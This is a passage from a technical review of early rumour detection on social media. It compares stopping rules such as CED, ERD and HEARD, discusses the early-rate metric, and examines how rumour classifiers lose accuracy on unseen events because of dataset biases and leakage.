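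Three days is a long time in breaking news, so the study is better evidence for the order in which features become useful than for how many hours a classifier needs. The researchers also calculated the language scores from all the tweets about a story combined, because their word-counting tool requires at least 50 words, much more than a single post offers.

Xia and Jia tested shorter delays when they compared RumorGuard with other models on Twitter15, Twitter16, Weibo16 and Weibo21. They report "relatively low accuracy" for every model when only the source post was available, and all improved substantially as comments arrived. However, on Twitter16, three of the older models became slightly less accurate after 12 hours, probably because later comments were less relevant.

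### CED: stop at a confidence threshold

The simplest stopping rule is to wait until the classifier's probability is high enough. CED (Credible Early Detection) reads reposts in groups of ten. After each group, a recurrent network updates p, the probability that the source post is a rumour. With a threshold of 0.875, the system labels the post a rumour as soon as p reaches that value and a non-rumour as soon as p falls below 0.125. Otherwise it reads the next group.

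If p is 0.60, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.91 after the first four groups, the system stops after 40 reposts and outputs "rumour". With the stricter threshold of 0.975, which the researchers also tested, it would continue.

Training pushes the network to give the correct label a high probability from the stopping point onwards, to keep that probability beyond the threshold, and to reach the threshold early. *CED* introduced the early rate to measure how soon a system decides. It is the share of a thread's posts that the system reads before deciding, averaged over all threads. An early rate of 0.10 means the system read a tenth of each thread on average.

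On Weibo, the fastest version had an early rate of 0.132 and reached a decision on more than 60% of threads after reading less than a tenth of their reposts. In a few cases, p never crossed either threshold, so the system read the whole thread. On a smaller Twitter dataset, early rates were between 0.32 and 0.53 and accuracy was only 70 to 74%, so the speed on Weibo may be partly due to easier data.

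The threshold is useful only if the probabilities are trustworthy. Zeng and Gao argue that a neural network's probability does not properly measure how confident one should be in its answer. A network may assign a probability of 95% to answers that are right only 75% of the time. Its probability may also cross the threshold on one group of reposts, and its answer may then reverse on the next.

### ERD: learn from rewards and penalties

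*Early Rumour Detection* (Zhou, Shu and colleagues, 2019) used reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from the resulting rewards and penalties. Its system, ERD, has one network that classifies the thread and another that decides after each small group of posts whether to stop or continue. The second network receives a reward for stopping when the classification is correct, a large penalty for stopping when it is wrong, and a very small penalty for continuing.

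The second network learns to estimate the total reward that each choice will bring. Suppose a correct answer earns 3, a wrong one costs 20 and each wait costs 0.01. These sizes are invented. If the classifier has an 85% chance of being right, stopping now is worth

0.85 × 3 − 0.15 × 20 = −0.45.

If the next group of posts would raise that chance to 95%, stopping then would be worth 1.85. ERD multiplies future rewards by 0.95 for each step of delay, so waiting is worth 0.95 × 1.85 − 0.01, or about 1.75, and the system should continue.

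One danger is that, with the same numbers, the system can do better by never answering. If more posts would not help and the chance of being right stays at 85%, stopping is still worth −0.45, whereas the total penalty for waiting indefinitely is at most 0.01 / (1 − 0.95) = 0.20.

Zhou and colleagues reported that, on 5,802 PHEME threads, ERD decided after 3.4 hours on average and was 85.8% accurate, compared with 87.3% for the same classifier reading whole threads. ERD read about four posts per thread, out of an average of 17. On Weibo16, it took 7.5 hours and was 93.3% accurate. Without the stopping network, the classifier needed at least 20 hours of posts to do as well on either dataset.

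One of their examples is a Weibo rumour from August 2012 that hairy crabs, a Chinese delicacy, contained harmful hormones. ERD flagged it after 34 minutes. The official rebuttal came after 24 hours, and 2.3 million users had taken part in the discussion within the first 12 hours. But a word for doubt became prominent in the posts only after ERD had flagged the rumour. Until then, the most distinctive words were about crabs, toxicity, amazement and food safety. ERD may therefore have flagged the rumour because it resembled a typical food scare, without any evidence that it was false.

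Later tests cast doubt on ERD's speed. Zeng and Gao ran the original code and found early rates of 0.976 on PHEME and at least 0.999 on two other datasets, so ERD almost always read to the end before deciding. They blame the rewards, which penalize wrong answers heavily and delays very little. Zeng and Gao were promoting a rival system, and different settings could explain part of the discrepancy. Still, it is hard to rely on a method that decides after four posts in one laboratory and after nearly all of them in another.

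### HEARD: predict whether the answer will change

Zeng and Gao's system, HEARD, is designed to stop once the classifier's label will no longer change. A recurrent network labels the thread after each group of posts, and HEARD counts how often the label changes. If the first five labels are rumour, non-rumour, rumour, rumour and rumour, the count is two.

A second network uses the timing of these changes to estimate λ(t), the rate at which further changes will occur at each future time t. Adding up this rate from the present time tᵢ onwards gives the expected number of changes still to come:

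expected changes = ∫ λ(t) dt, from tᵢ to infinity.

For example, if the rate is 0.6 changes an hour now and decays as 0.6e^(−t/2), with t in hours from now, the expected number of further changes is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so the system should keep reading. If the rate is 0.05 now and decays the same way, the expected number is 0.1, which rounds to zero, so the system can stop.

This is a neural version of the Hawkes model that Naumzik and Feuerriegel fitted to retweets. The ordinary model assumes that the effect of each event fades steadily, whereas a neural network can learn less regular patterns, such as a quiet period followed by renewed argument. HEARD's training also includes a penalty of −ln(1 − s), where s is the share of the thread already read. The penalty rises from 0.11 after a tenth of the thread to 2.30 after nine tenths.

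A classifier's answer can be stable and still be wrong. Zeng and Gao acknowledge that a false rumour may have steady support for a long time before an authority refutes it, and that the correction often attracts little discussion. HEARD could then stop early and confidently with the wrong label. In the opposite case, irrelevant posts keep changing the classifier's answer and delay a decision that was correct at the start.

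### Testing the three systems on BEARD

Zeng and Gao also built BEARD, a dataset designed for early detection. They took 531 rumours from the fact-checks on Snopes and 667 non-rumours from its news section, all published between March 2015 and January 2021. For each claim, they searched Twitter backwards from the date of the earliest fact-check, extending the search until it added less than 1% to the posts from the previous one. They discarded everything posted after the fact-check so that a classifier could not use the verdict. The dataset has about 3.3 million posts.

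The table gives accuracy, with the early rate in brackets. The first row shows results for a BERT model that reads only the first post. The "Twitter events" are 992 stories that Ma and colleagues released in 2016.

| System | Twitter events | PHEME | BEARD |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, first post only | 62.3% (0.026) | 83.9% (0.163) | 56.5% (0.091) |
| ERD | 69.6% (0.999) | 78.4% (0.976) | 70.9% (1.000) |
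| CED | 68.5% (0.811) | 80.0% (0.884) | 76.9% (0.674) |
| HEARD | 71.6% (0.348) | 82.3% (0.284) | 78.9% (0.490) |

HEARD was more accurate than ERD and CED on all three datasets and needed much less input. On PHEME, with a limit of 48 hours, it reached a decision in a little under six hours on average. Zeng and Gao warn that this speed could be misleading, because the dataset may leave out the real beginning of many rumours.

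PHEME is also the only dataset on which a classifier using only the first post beat every other system. Zeng and Gao found that words such as "breaking", "hostages", "shot" and "cafe" were strongly associated with its labels, so BERT could do well by recognising the vocabulary of particular stories. On BEARD, where they found no such bias, BERT was 56.5% accurate, compared with 55.7% for always answering "non-rumour".

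The researchers gave accuracy, earliness and stability equal weight in a single score. HEARD scored 0.765 on BEARD and BERT scored 0.758, although BERT was hardly better than guessing. A program that always answered "non-rumour" after the first post would score about 0.82, because it would be very early and never change its answer. A useless system can therefore outscore a useful one, so accuracy and delay are more informative when reported separately.

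### An LLM that answers once

CED, ERD and HEARD all train the classifier and the stopping rule together, which takes many labelled threads. Zeng and colleagues separated the two. A large language model (LLM) classifies the thread without further training, and a much smaller network, the agent, learns when to query it.

This arrangement also saves computation. If an LLM reread a 100-post thread after every new post, it would process 1 + 2 + … + 100 = 5,050 posts. With the agent, the LLM reads the thread once, up to the stopping point, and gives a yes-or-no answer on whether the posts describe a rumour.

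The agent learns by imitation, so nobody has to decide how large the rewards and penalties should be. The researchers took 50 labelled threads and had the LLM classify each one after every post. They compared its answers with the correct label and derived three kinds of example behaviour:

- The conservative expert stops at the first post from which the LLM's answer is correct and never changes again.
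- The early-action expert stops at the first correct answer, even if the LLM later changes it.
- The misleading expert stops at the post from which the answer is wrong and stays wrong. It shows the agent what to avoid.

Suppose a thread is a rumour and the LLM successively answers no, yes, no, yes, yes and yes. The early-action expert stops after post 2 and the conservative expert stops after post 4. If the answers for another rumour are yes, no, no and no, the misleading expert stops after post 2.

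During training, another network learns to distinguish the agent's choices from the experts'. The agent receives a reward when its behaviour resembles that of the two good experts and differs from that of the misleading one. It also trains on 100 unlabelled threads. The conservative expert has a weight of 0.70 and the others 0.15 each. Reducing the conservative expert's weight generally made decisions earlier but less accurate.

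The next table gives macro-F1, with the early rate in brackets where the system set its own stopping point. "ChatGPT" is GPT-4o mini, and the other LLMs are Llama 3 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion). All three are small by current standards. HEARD was trained on the same 50 labelled threads.

| Method | PHEME | Twitter events | BEARD | COVID-19 threads |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, first post only | 0.457 | 0.593 | 0.505 | 0.378 |
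| Mistral, first post only | 0.571 | 0.543 | 0.443 | 0.493 |
| ChatGPT, first post only | 0.604 | 0.535 | 0.445 | 0.578 |
| HEARD | 0.501 (0.266) | 0.627 (0.647) | 0.553 (0.337) | 0.530 (0.175) |
| ChatGPT with agent | 0.646 (0.205) | 0.702 (0.526) | 0.546 (0.545) | 0.586 (0.366) |

Tossing a coin would give a macro-F1 of about 0.49 on PHEME and 0.50 on BEARD. The twelve scores for LLMs that saw only the first post average 0.51, and five are below 0.50. The best, ChatGPT's 0.604 on PHEME, is better than chance but far too low for automatic warnings. These LLMs were given no PHEME training data to learn which words went with which label, and they scored far below BERT on the same first posts.

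Waiting for replies helped ChatGPT a good deal on the Twitter events and on BEARD, and slightly on PHEME. On the COVID-19 threads, the gain of 0.008 was smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The stopping points also varied widely between runs. On the Twitter events, the early rate averaged 0.526 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.402.

How the agent compares with HEARD depends on how many labelled threads are available. With 50 labelled threads from BEARD, HEARD scored 0.553. With about 700 in the earlier study, its F1 was 0.788, far above any LLM's score on that dataset. The agent is therefore most useful for a new kind of story with few labelled examples. Even with only ten labelled PHEME threads, it scored 0.658.

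### From PHEME to COVID-19

Zeng and colleagues also trained the agent on datasets collected before the pandemic and tested it on COVID-19 threads.

| Training data for the agent | Macro-F1 with ChatGPT | Early rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| COVID-19 threads | 0.586 | 0.366 |
| Twitter events | 0.546 | 0.434 |
| PHEME | 0.521 | 0.018 |
| None, first post only | 0.578 | – |

The agent trained on PHEME stopped after reading less than 2% of each thread on average, and its score of 0.521 was close to chance. ChatGPT scored 0.578 from the first post alone, so in this case the agent lowered the LLM's score. HEARD scored 0.341 after training on PHEME, while ERD scored 0.316 and CED scored 0.394.

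One possible reason is that the agent learned how many posts to read from threads of a different length. An early rate of 0.205 in a 17-post PHEME thread corresponds to three or four posts. In a 190-post thread, the same number would give a rate of about 0.018. Zeng and colleagues suggest another reason, that general knowledge of when to stop reading helps a weak LLM, but a stronger one benefits more from information about the new event. Llama 3 still improved, from 0.378 on the first post to 0.442 with the agent trained on PHEME. Zeng and colleagues recommend training the agent on a few threads from the new event, but somebody would have to label those threads while the rumour was still spreading.

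### What early rate misses

Suppose two threads each end with 100 posts, and a system decides after the tenth post in both, giving an early rate of 0.10. The tenth post arrives within ten minutes in the first thread and after ten hours in the second. On the logarithmic curve fitted to the tweet data of Pfeffer and colleagues, the source post would have had 19% of its first-day views by the time of the decision in the first thread and 85% in the second.

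The number of posts is also a poor measure of how many people have seen a claim. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a claim that police in Ferguson had shot a teenager for stealing candy. The account that posted it had 873,021 followers, and one of the people who replied had six. Early rate counts a post from each equally, so a system could use only a tiny share of the thread and still reach its decision after most of the audience had seen the claim.

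Nobody can calculate a thread's early rate while the thread is still growing, because the rate depends on its final length. Ten posts are half of a thread that ends at 20 posts but 1% of one that ends at 1,000. The BERT model in Zeng and Gao's comparison always used one post, yet its early rate was 0.026 on the Twitter events and 0.163 on PHEME, because PHEME threads are shorter. Early rates from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and a researcher could lower a system's early rate by collecting replies for longer.

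Detection may also seem faster than it is because datasets can miss a rumour's earliest posts. Zeng and Gao searched again for the origins of rumours in older datasets. PHEME's posts about a drawing wrongly attributed to the street artist Banksy after the Charlie Hebdo attack begin at midnight on 8 January 2015. The new search found a post from 20:09 the previous evening and a denial at 23:48. A system that decided ten minutes into the PHEME version would have done so more than four hours after that earlier post, and after the denial. The Twitter dataset's posts about a picture of a supposedly translucent butterfly begin in July 2015, but people had been sharing the picture since at least February 2013 and calling it fake since June 2013.

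Researchers working on related problems often measure delay in absolute units. *Contextualized Early Detection of Online Firestorms* (2026), which concerns sudden waves of online outrage, has an LLM reread a discussion every five comments, up to 100, and records the comment at which it gives a warning. The system in *Snugi-AI-v2 @ eRisk 2026 Task 2* (2026) looks for signs of depression in people's posts, which arrive in rounds. A learned stopping rule raised the alarm at a median of round 6, with 16 false alarms, while a fixed threshold did so at a median of round 14, with 13. Anyone running such a system can use these figures to weigh eight rounds of delay against three more false alarms. For rumours, the equivalent would be the minutes since the earliest known post and an estimate of how many people had seen the claim by then.

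## Do the classifiers work on events they have not seen before?

Classifiers built before 2023 lost most of their advantage over guessing when researchers tested them on new events. On Twitter15 and Twitter16, where guessing is right 25% of the time, their accuracy fell from 73–90% to 29–44%. Results were better on PHEME, where classifiers kept some of their ability to tell rumours from other posts in an unfamiliar event, and on one Weibo dataset, where a classifier that used the comments lost hardly any accuracy on newer posts.

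### The same classifiers with events mixed and separated

In *Probing Spurious Correlations in Popular Event-Based Rumor Detection Benchmarks*, Wu and Hooi (2022) tested eight classifiers on Twitter15, Twitter16 and PHEME. Four used the way posts spread, including BiGCN, the graph network that reads each thread in both directions. The other four were language models, including BERT. Wu and Hooi tested each classifier on a random split, which mixed events across the training and test data, and on a split that kept the events separate, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

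The sample from PHEME has 973 threads, with nearly equal numbers in each of the four classes, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, as on the other two datasets. The table gives the range of accuracy across the eight classifiers.

| Dataset | Events mixed | Events separated |
|---|---:|---:|
| Twitter15 | 74.0–89.2% | 30.5–42.8% |
| Twitter16 | 72.7–90.2% | 28.8–44.3% |
| PHEME | 58.3–69.2% | 37.3–43.4% |

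Of the eight classifiers, BiGCN had the highest accuracy on all three datasets after the separation, though on PHEME it beat a small version of BERT by only 0.03 points. A much simpler network, which averaged the word counts of the source post and its comments, was more accurate than all eight on Twitter15, at 48.7%, but reached only 32.6% on PHEME. The added complexity of the more elaborate classifiers therefore brought little or no benefit on new events.

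The fall was smaller on PHEME, mainly because the scores with mixed events were already lower. This may be due to how each dataset defines an event. In Twitter15, an event is usually a single claim with a single label. A large PHEME event such as the Charlie Hebdo attack contains many stories, some true and some false, as well as non-rumours, so recognising the event does not reveal the label. Wu and Hooi instead point to PHEME's labels, which they describe as assigned post by post, but the journalists who annotated PHEME judged truth story by story.

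Researchers disagree on whether Twitter15 and Twitter16 can be separated by event. Wu and Hooi used event identifiers that they describe as publicly available, and counted 298 events in one dataset and 182 in the other. Both Kochkina and colleagues and Mu and colleagues report that the datasets do not come grouped by event. The main finding doesn't depend on the identifiers, however, because splitting the same datasets by date produced similar scores.

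### Leaving out one PHEME event at a time

Kochkina and colleagues report that, in earlier studies of PHEME, classifiers scored up to about 38% lower with leave-one-event-out testing, which holds back each event in turn, than with random splits.

In their own tests with all four classes, BERT was 62.8% accurate and BiGCN 55.5%. Neither result is impressive, because a program that always answered "non-rumour" would be 62.6% accurate. The classifiers did better on macro-F1, which counts each class equally. BERT scored 0.336, compared with 0.19 for always answering "non-rumour".

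Classifiers that tell rumours from non-rumours transfer more easily to new events. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras (2023), in *It's about Time*, tested this on 5,802 PHEME posts. BERT, reading only the source post, had a macro-F1 of 84.8% with random splits and 70.7% with leave-one-event-out testing. Tossing a coin would give about 49%, so BERT had learned something that applied to an event it had not seen, perhaps the phrases people use when they pass on unconfirmed news.

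The method has three weaknesses. First, scores on small events are unstable. For example, the Essien hoax has 14 threads, so one wrong answer changes the accuracy by 7 percentage points. Second, the five largest events are alike (three armed attacks, the unrest after a police shooting and a plane crash), and a classifier that transfers from one attack to another might still fail on a health scare. Third, when the test event is the Ferguson unrest of August 2014, the training data include events from 2015, which a system running at the time could not have used.

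### Training on older posts and testing on newer ones

A chronological split avoids that last problem. Mu and colleagues compared random splits with chronological ones, training on older posts and testing on newer ones, and then the reverse. Besides the datasets already described, they used Weibo20, a collection of 6,068 posts with labels from the same debunking service as Weibo16.

The table shows accuracy for some of the researchers' classifiers. The transformer processes the source post and the sequence of comments separately, then combines the results. The researchers removed the source post for the rows marked "comments only".

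| Classifier and dataset | Random split | Older to newer | Newer to older |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT, Twitter15 | 61.5% | 36.6% | 36.7% |
| BiGCN, Twitter15 | 83.8% | 41.5% | 49.8% |
| BiGCN, Twitter16 | 85.4% | 48.9% | 51.7% |
| BiGCN, Weibo16 | 89.2% | 84.3% | 76.2% |
| Transformer, Weibo16 | 95.5% | 94.6% | 79.2% |
| Transformer, Weibo16, comments only | 92.9% | 93.8% | 73.0% |
| Transformer, Weibo20 | 95.9% | 85.0% | 94.0% |
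| Transformer, Weibo20, comments only | 92.5% | 85.1% | 94.4% |

BiGCN's accuracy on Twitter15 fell by half when it classified newer posts, while the transformer's accuracy on Weibo16 fell by less than one percentage point.

The comments-only test suggests why. Without the claim itself, the transformer was still 93.8% accurate on the newer Weibo16 posts. Mu and colleagues then compared the words in the two sets of comments and found that debunking words, such as "false", "really?" and "truth", were more common under false rumours, while comments on the other posts used more words about daily life. People challenge rumours about food and traffic fines with the same few words, so a classifier that has learned those words does not need information about the topic.

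This is real generalisation, but it may be of limited use for early detection. The classifier could draw on comments from any stage of a long discussion, so it may often have detected that commenters had already debunked the claim. If the non-rumours came from mainstream news accounts, as Mu and colleagues describe them, the classifier could also have learned how people comment on professional news.

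The exception also disappears when the transformer is trained on newer Weibo16 posts and tested on the oldest ones. Its accuracy was then only 79.2%, or 73.0% from comments alone, so the way people commented must also have differed between the periods. On Weibo20, by contrast, newer posts were harder to classify than older ones. A small loss of accuracy on one chronological split is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will work on the next year's rumours.

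### Transfer to another dataset

Kochkina and colleagues set a harder test by training classifiers on one dataset and testing them on another. Twitter15 and PHEME come from roughly the same years and share some topics, so the researchers expected the classifiers to transfer reasonably well. The table shows accuracy on the four classes. "Branch LSTM" is a recurrent network that reads each line of replies in order.

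| Classifier | Within Twitter15 | PHEME to Twitter15 | Within PHEME | Twitter15 to PHEME |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BiGCN | 88.6% | 40.0% | 55.5% | 17.9% |
| BERT | 86.7% | 37.7% | 62.8% | 15.2% |
| Branch LSTM | 59.1% | 30.0% | 61.0% | 25.1% |

When models are trained and tested on the same dataset, the Twitter15 figures come from five-way splits that mix events, and the PHEME figures come from leave-one-event-out testing. BiGCN's accuracy on Twitter15 fell by more than half when it was trained on PHEME instead. When it was trained on Twitter15 and tested on PHEME, its accuracy was 17.9%, worse than guessing among four classes.

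That last result is partly due to the mix of classes. Non-rumours make up a quarter of Twitter15 but 63% of PHEME, so a classifier trained on Twitter15 will tend to predict too many rumours in PHEME. On macro-F1, which reduces the effect of this imbalance, BiGCN scored 0.194, slightly below the score of about 0.21 expected from random guessing.

The classifiers' ranking also changed, with Branch LSTM the weakest of these three on Twitter15 but the strongest after moving from Twitter15 to PHEME. A small lead on one dataset, which is what most papers on new methods report, is therefore a poor guide to which classifier will work best elsewhere.

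The same researchers also built a dataset of tweets from the COVID-19 pandemic, posted four or more years after most of the training data. They started with 62 false claims, such as that 5G causes the coronavirus, and used search programs to find tweets about them with over 100 retweets. Three annotators judged whether each tweet was relevant, and three judged whether it agreed with the claim. The final dataset has 775 threads, 481 labelled "false" and 294 labelled "true".

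No combination of classifier and training data was more than 46.1% accurate on these threads, and BiGCN's accuracy ranged from 2.4 to 20.5%. These figures make the classifiers look worse than they are, because they had learned three or four classes and the COVID-19 data contain only two. Every label of "unverified" or "non-rumour" therefore counted as wrong. BERT, trained on PHEME's four classes, was 0.5% accurate because it gave nearly every thread one of those two labels.

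Kochkina and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four models trained only on true and false rumours. The best accuracy was 60.6%, lower than the 62.1% from always answering "false". BERT had reached 92.7% on the same two-class task within Twitter15. The mismatch in classes explains the extremely low earlier scores, but removing it did not produce a useful classifier.

The labels may explain some of the remaining failure. All 62 claims are false, and a thread counts as true if its source tweet denies the claim, so the classifier has to separate people who repeat a falsehood from people who reject it. Twitter15 treats denials similarly, but PHEME does not.

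### Event names that stand in for labels

The largest event in Twitter15 is the death of the actor Paul Walker. Wu and Hooi found 80 posts about it, all labelled true, and 78 of them contain his name. A random split puts most of these posts in the training set, so a classifier can label the rest correctly by recognising the name. Events with more than five posts that share keywords account for over 70% of Twitter15 and Twitter16.

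The collection method made such links almost inevitable. According to *An Analytical Emotion Framework of Rumour Threads on Social Media*, the team behind one of Twitter15's source collections took keywords from the web addresses of Snopes articles, then added, removed or replaced words until a Twitter search returned the right posts. The search terms were mostly neutral names of people, places and things, but every post a search returned received the same verdict.

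A small invented dataset shows how this can mislead a classifier that only counts words. The dataset has four stories with ten posts each. Every post contains its story's main word, and some also contain "breaking".

| Story | Label | Main word | Posts with "breaking" |
|---|---|---|---:|
| An actor has died | True | actor | 6 |
| A shark is swimming in a flooded street | False | shark | 2 |
| The mayor has resigned | True | mayor | 3 |
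| A band will give a free concert | False | concert | 7 |

The classifier gives each word a weight of ln[(t + 1) / (f + 1)], where t is the number of true training posts that contain the word and f is the number of false ones. It adds up the weights of the words in a post and labels the post "true" if the total is positive and "false" if it is negative. If the total is zero, it picks either label with equal probability. For simplicity, the example ignores all other words.

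Suppose a random split puts eight posts from each story into the training data and two into the test data. "Actor" and "mayor" each have a weight of ln(9/1) = 2.20, and "shark" and "concert" each have a weight of −2.20. "Breaking" is about equally common in true and false posts, so its weight is close to zero. The classifier labels all eight test posts correctly.

Now suppose the classifier trains on all the posts about the actor and the shark, then classifies those about the mayor and the concert. The words "mayor" and "concert" don't appear in the training posts, so they have no weight. "Breaking" appeared in six true posts and two false ones, which gives it a weight of ln(7/3) = 0.85. The classifier therefore gets the three mayor posts with "breaking" right and the seven concert posts with "breaking" wrong. It guesses at random on the other ten posts and gets about five right, for a total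 of about 8 out of 20, or 40%.

The classifier scored 100% in the first test entirely by memorising stories. In the second test, the one word that appeared in every story made it perform worse than chance, because that word's link with truth was a coincidence in the two training stories.

Real word-counting classifiers behave much like this. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras trained one on Twitter15 to separate rumours from non-rumours, using 5,000 words and short phrases. With random splits, it had a macro-F1 of 85.0% and BERT had 87.9%. On newer posts, its score fell to 56.4% and BERT's fell to 52.9%. BERT's richer representation of language gave it no advantage on the newer Twitter15 posts, but BERT was clearly better than word-counting on newer posts in PHEME and Weibo16.

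Mu and colleagues also measured how much the text improved a classifier's accuracy under each kind of split. Their linear classifier used the author's profile and the words of the source post. On Twitter15 with a random split, it was 73.9% accurate with the words and 38.3% accurate without them, a difference of about 36 percentage points. When the test posts were newer than the training posts, the words added only about four points, raising accuracy from 37.5% to 41.3%, so most of what the classifier had learned from the text applied only to stories in its training data.

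### Copies, merged sources and wrong labels

Some test posts are nearly identical to training posts. For example, Twitter15 contains several versions of a joke about the driver who died with Paul Walker, and a random split put six of them in the training data and four in the test data. Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras counted such copies by edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one post into another, with a limit of 20. By this measure, 23% of the test posts in Twitter15 were near-copies of training posts under random splits, compared with 30% in Twitter16, 16% in PHEME and 14% in Weibo16. Under chronological splits, the shares were between 2% and 7%.

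BERT correctly labelled all 35 near-copies in one Twitter15 test set, but it also got 102 of the other 114 posts (89%) right, compared with 57% of posts on a chronological split. Deleting near-copies would therefore remove only a small part of the difference, because differently worded posts about the same event still share names and a label.

Twitter16 contains another false clue because its makers combined several sources. Wu and Hooi trace its posts to four sources, and all the posts from one of them, the research that produced PHEME, are labelled "true". Those posts drew an average of 308 comments and reposts over 185 hours, while the averages for the other three sources range from 338 to 623 comments and reposts and from 567 to 1,215 hours. A classifier could learn to recognise the source from the pattern of activity and infer the label from the source.

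To see how much this could help, the researchers trained a random forest on just the number of comments and reposts each post received and the length of time they spanned. When the training and test events were different, it was 55.6% accurate on Twitter16, well above BiGCN's 44.3%. On PHEME, which has a single source, it was 26.9% accurate, about the same as guessing. Even an event-separated split can therefore overstate performance if the dataset's classes come from different sources.

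Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras found that the rumours and non-rumours in Twitter16 and Weibo16 come from different periods, so any word that indicates when a post was written could also indicate its label. They had to sort each class by date separately, because otherwise the newest posts would all have belonged to one class.

Some labels are wrong. After Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014, Snopes rated a claim about the disaster as false because its picture was fabricated. The keyword search for that claim also found a tweet linking to a genuine Reuters photograph, and the tweet entered Twitter15 with the label "false". Such errors make a classifier associate the event's name with falsehood even more strongly. Wu and Hooi give this example but do not estimate how common such errors are.

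Similar problems affect many other datasets. *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation* (2024) tested whether individual keywords could predict the labels much better than chance. It warns of spurious links between words and labels in six datasets of short claims and six of longer texts.

### Changing vocabulary

New events bring new words and give old words new associations. Researchers call the resulting loss of accuracy temporal drift. One measure of vocabulary overlap is the number of distinct words found in both the training and test data, divided by the number found in either. On Twitter15, Mu and colleagues found an overlap of 19.6% with a random split and 11.2% when the test posts were newer than the training posts. Drift also affects classifiers that use pictures. In a dataset of tweets with images, a classifier that saw only the images was 72.6% accurate with a random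 split and 65.5% accurate on newer posts. Accuracy was higher with the random split because rumours about the same event often came with similar pictures.

Kochkina and colleagues used a measure that also takes account of how often each word occurs, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / qᵢ)

Here pᵢ is word i's share of all words in the test data and qᵢ is its share in the training data. A word that makes up 2% of the test data and 0.5% of the training data adds 0.02 × log₂ 4, or 0.04, to the divergence. The divergence is zero if every word has the same share in both. Across 13 pairs of training and test data, its correlation with average accuracy was −0.76, so classifiers tended to do worse when the vocabularies differed more.

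The correlation fits the idea that changing vocabulary causes part of the loss, but it is probably inflated. Several of the 13 pairs use the COVID-19 threads, where the missing classes lowered accuracy regardless of vocabulary. Better evidence comes from versions of the models that were also trained on unlabelled tweets about COVID-19. They usually did better on the COVID-19 threads than the original models, though their scores were still low.

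### Are the tests too harsh?

One objection to testing only on new rumours is that old ones return, and a system that recognises them is useful. For example, Twitter16 contains 15 similar posts about Steve Jobs's adoption and Syrian father, and Weibo16 has several versions of a warning that a woman died after drinking from a dirty can. A test that removes every familiar story doesn't measure how well a classifier catches these.

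How much this matters depends on how common long-standing rumours are. They made up less than 5% of the data in the chronological tests by Mu, Bontcheva and Aletras. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate on familiar stories and 43% accurate on new ones, roughly the best figures for Twitter15 with events mixed and separated, respectively. Its overall accuracy is 45% if 5% of the posts concern familiar stories, and 67% if half of them do.

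The 5% figure may be too low, because edit distance misses old rumours that have been reworded. The datasets also concentrate on news stories that people discussed only briefly, whereas many of the claims that Arora and colleagues took from X also appeared on Bluesky. But a program can handle recurring claims by matching them to existing fact-checks. A classifier that predicts veracity is useful mainly for claims nobody has checked yet, so the event-separated score is the relevant one.

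A sensible compromise is to report the two kinds of accuracy separately. Mu and colleagues suggest calculating a score that leaves out test rumours similar to those in the training data. Their data contained nine versions of a false report that a famous Chinese actor had died. With a random split, the transformer classified every version in the test set correctly, but that doesn't show how it would have handled the first one.

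In some respects, the transfer tests are harder than real use. Datasets define their classes differently, and Kochkina and colleagues kept each model's original settings instead of adjusting them to the new data. A platform could also retrain its classifier as events unfold, and in Kochkina and colleagues' experiments, adding a few labelled threads about each COVID-19 claim raised the scores. Wu and Hooi recovered some accuracy by adding information about each author's other posts.

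The tests are lenient in other respects. Separating events doesn't remove clues such as the spreading patterns of different sources. BERT also came out in 2018, several years after the events in these datasets, so its training text may have described how some of the stories ended. A system assessing a rumour an hour after an attack wouldn't have that information.

### Splits in papers from 2025 and 2026

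*It's about Time* lists 20 papers from 2020 to 2022 that split their data at random, and many newer papers still do. Xia and Jia split all five of their datasets this way, so the 88.3% they report for RumorGuard on Twitter15 does not show how well it would perform on new events. *CausalMamba* (2025) used 70% of Twitter15 for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing, and does not mention keeping each event within one of these sets.

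Results for individual events can also be misleading, because they can look like leave-one-event-out tests when they are not. *LLM-Enhanced Rumor Detection via Virtual Node Induced Edge Prediction* gives separate accuracies for five PHEME events, from 82.9% on the Sydney siege to 92.3% on Charlie Hebdo. The researchers sampled their training and test threads from the whole dataset, so the classifier had already trained on other threads about the same events.

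Some recent papers do separate training events from test events. *Rumor Detection by Multi-task Suffix Learning based on Time-series Dual Sentiments* (2025) trained on three PHEME events, validated on three others and tested on Ferguson, Prince and Essien. It also tested transfer from Twitter to Reddit, from PHEME to the older Twitter datasets, and from earlier posts to later ones. *Lifelong Evolution* (2025) reports results on PHEME and Twitter16 events that it treats as newly emerging, using a method that updates itself with recent information and labelled examples. *C3T* (2026), which predicts sentiment in PHEME threads rather than whether they contain rumours, kept the Sydney siege for testing so that the model could not rely on names, hashtags, users and claims repeated between the training and test data.

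Newer tests of related classifiers have found the same weakness. *Truth over Tricks* (2025) turned questions with known answers into two datasets of true and false statements with as few stylistic clues as possible. Existing misinformation detectors did only slightly better than chance on these statements, with performance up to 39.8% lower than on a standard dataset about vaccines. The statements have no replies, so the result applies only to classifiers that classify a claim by its text, not to those that use whole threads.

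*Does Neural Complexity Improve Health Misinformation Detection?* (2026) compared several families of models on two COVID-19 datasets, with splits that controlled for duplicate posts. Nearly every family scored almost perfectly on one dataset, which the paper treats as a reason to examine how that dataset was built. It recommends training on some health topics and testing on others, such as mpox, cancer and nutrition.

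## Do newer methods and large language models handle new events better?

Newer methods recover part of the accuracy that classifiers lose on new events, but most need something scarce in a rumour's first hour, such as replies, labelled examples or an author with a long record. Large language models (LLMs) need no labelled examples, and those with a search tool can look for evidence. It is less clear how well they judge rumours about new events, because most tests have used old events or already debunked claims.

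### The author's other posts

Wu and Hooi designed Publisher Style Aggregation (PSA) to imitate a fact-checker who reads a user's page before judging a post. The program collects the user's source posts from the dataset, represents each word by a vector, and sums or averages the vectors at each word position across the posts. It then scans the result with small filters that detect patterns three to five words long, and keeps the strongest response from each filter. Finally, it adds this summary of the user's style to the features of the post it has to classify.

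The table gives accuracy on events that did not occur in the training data.

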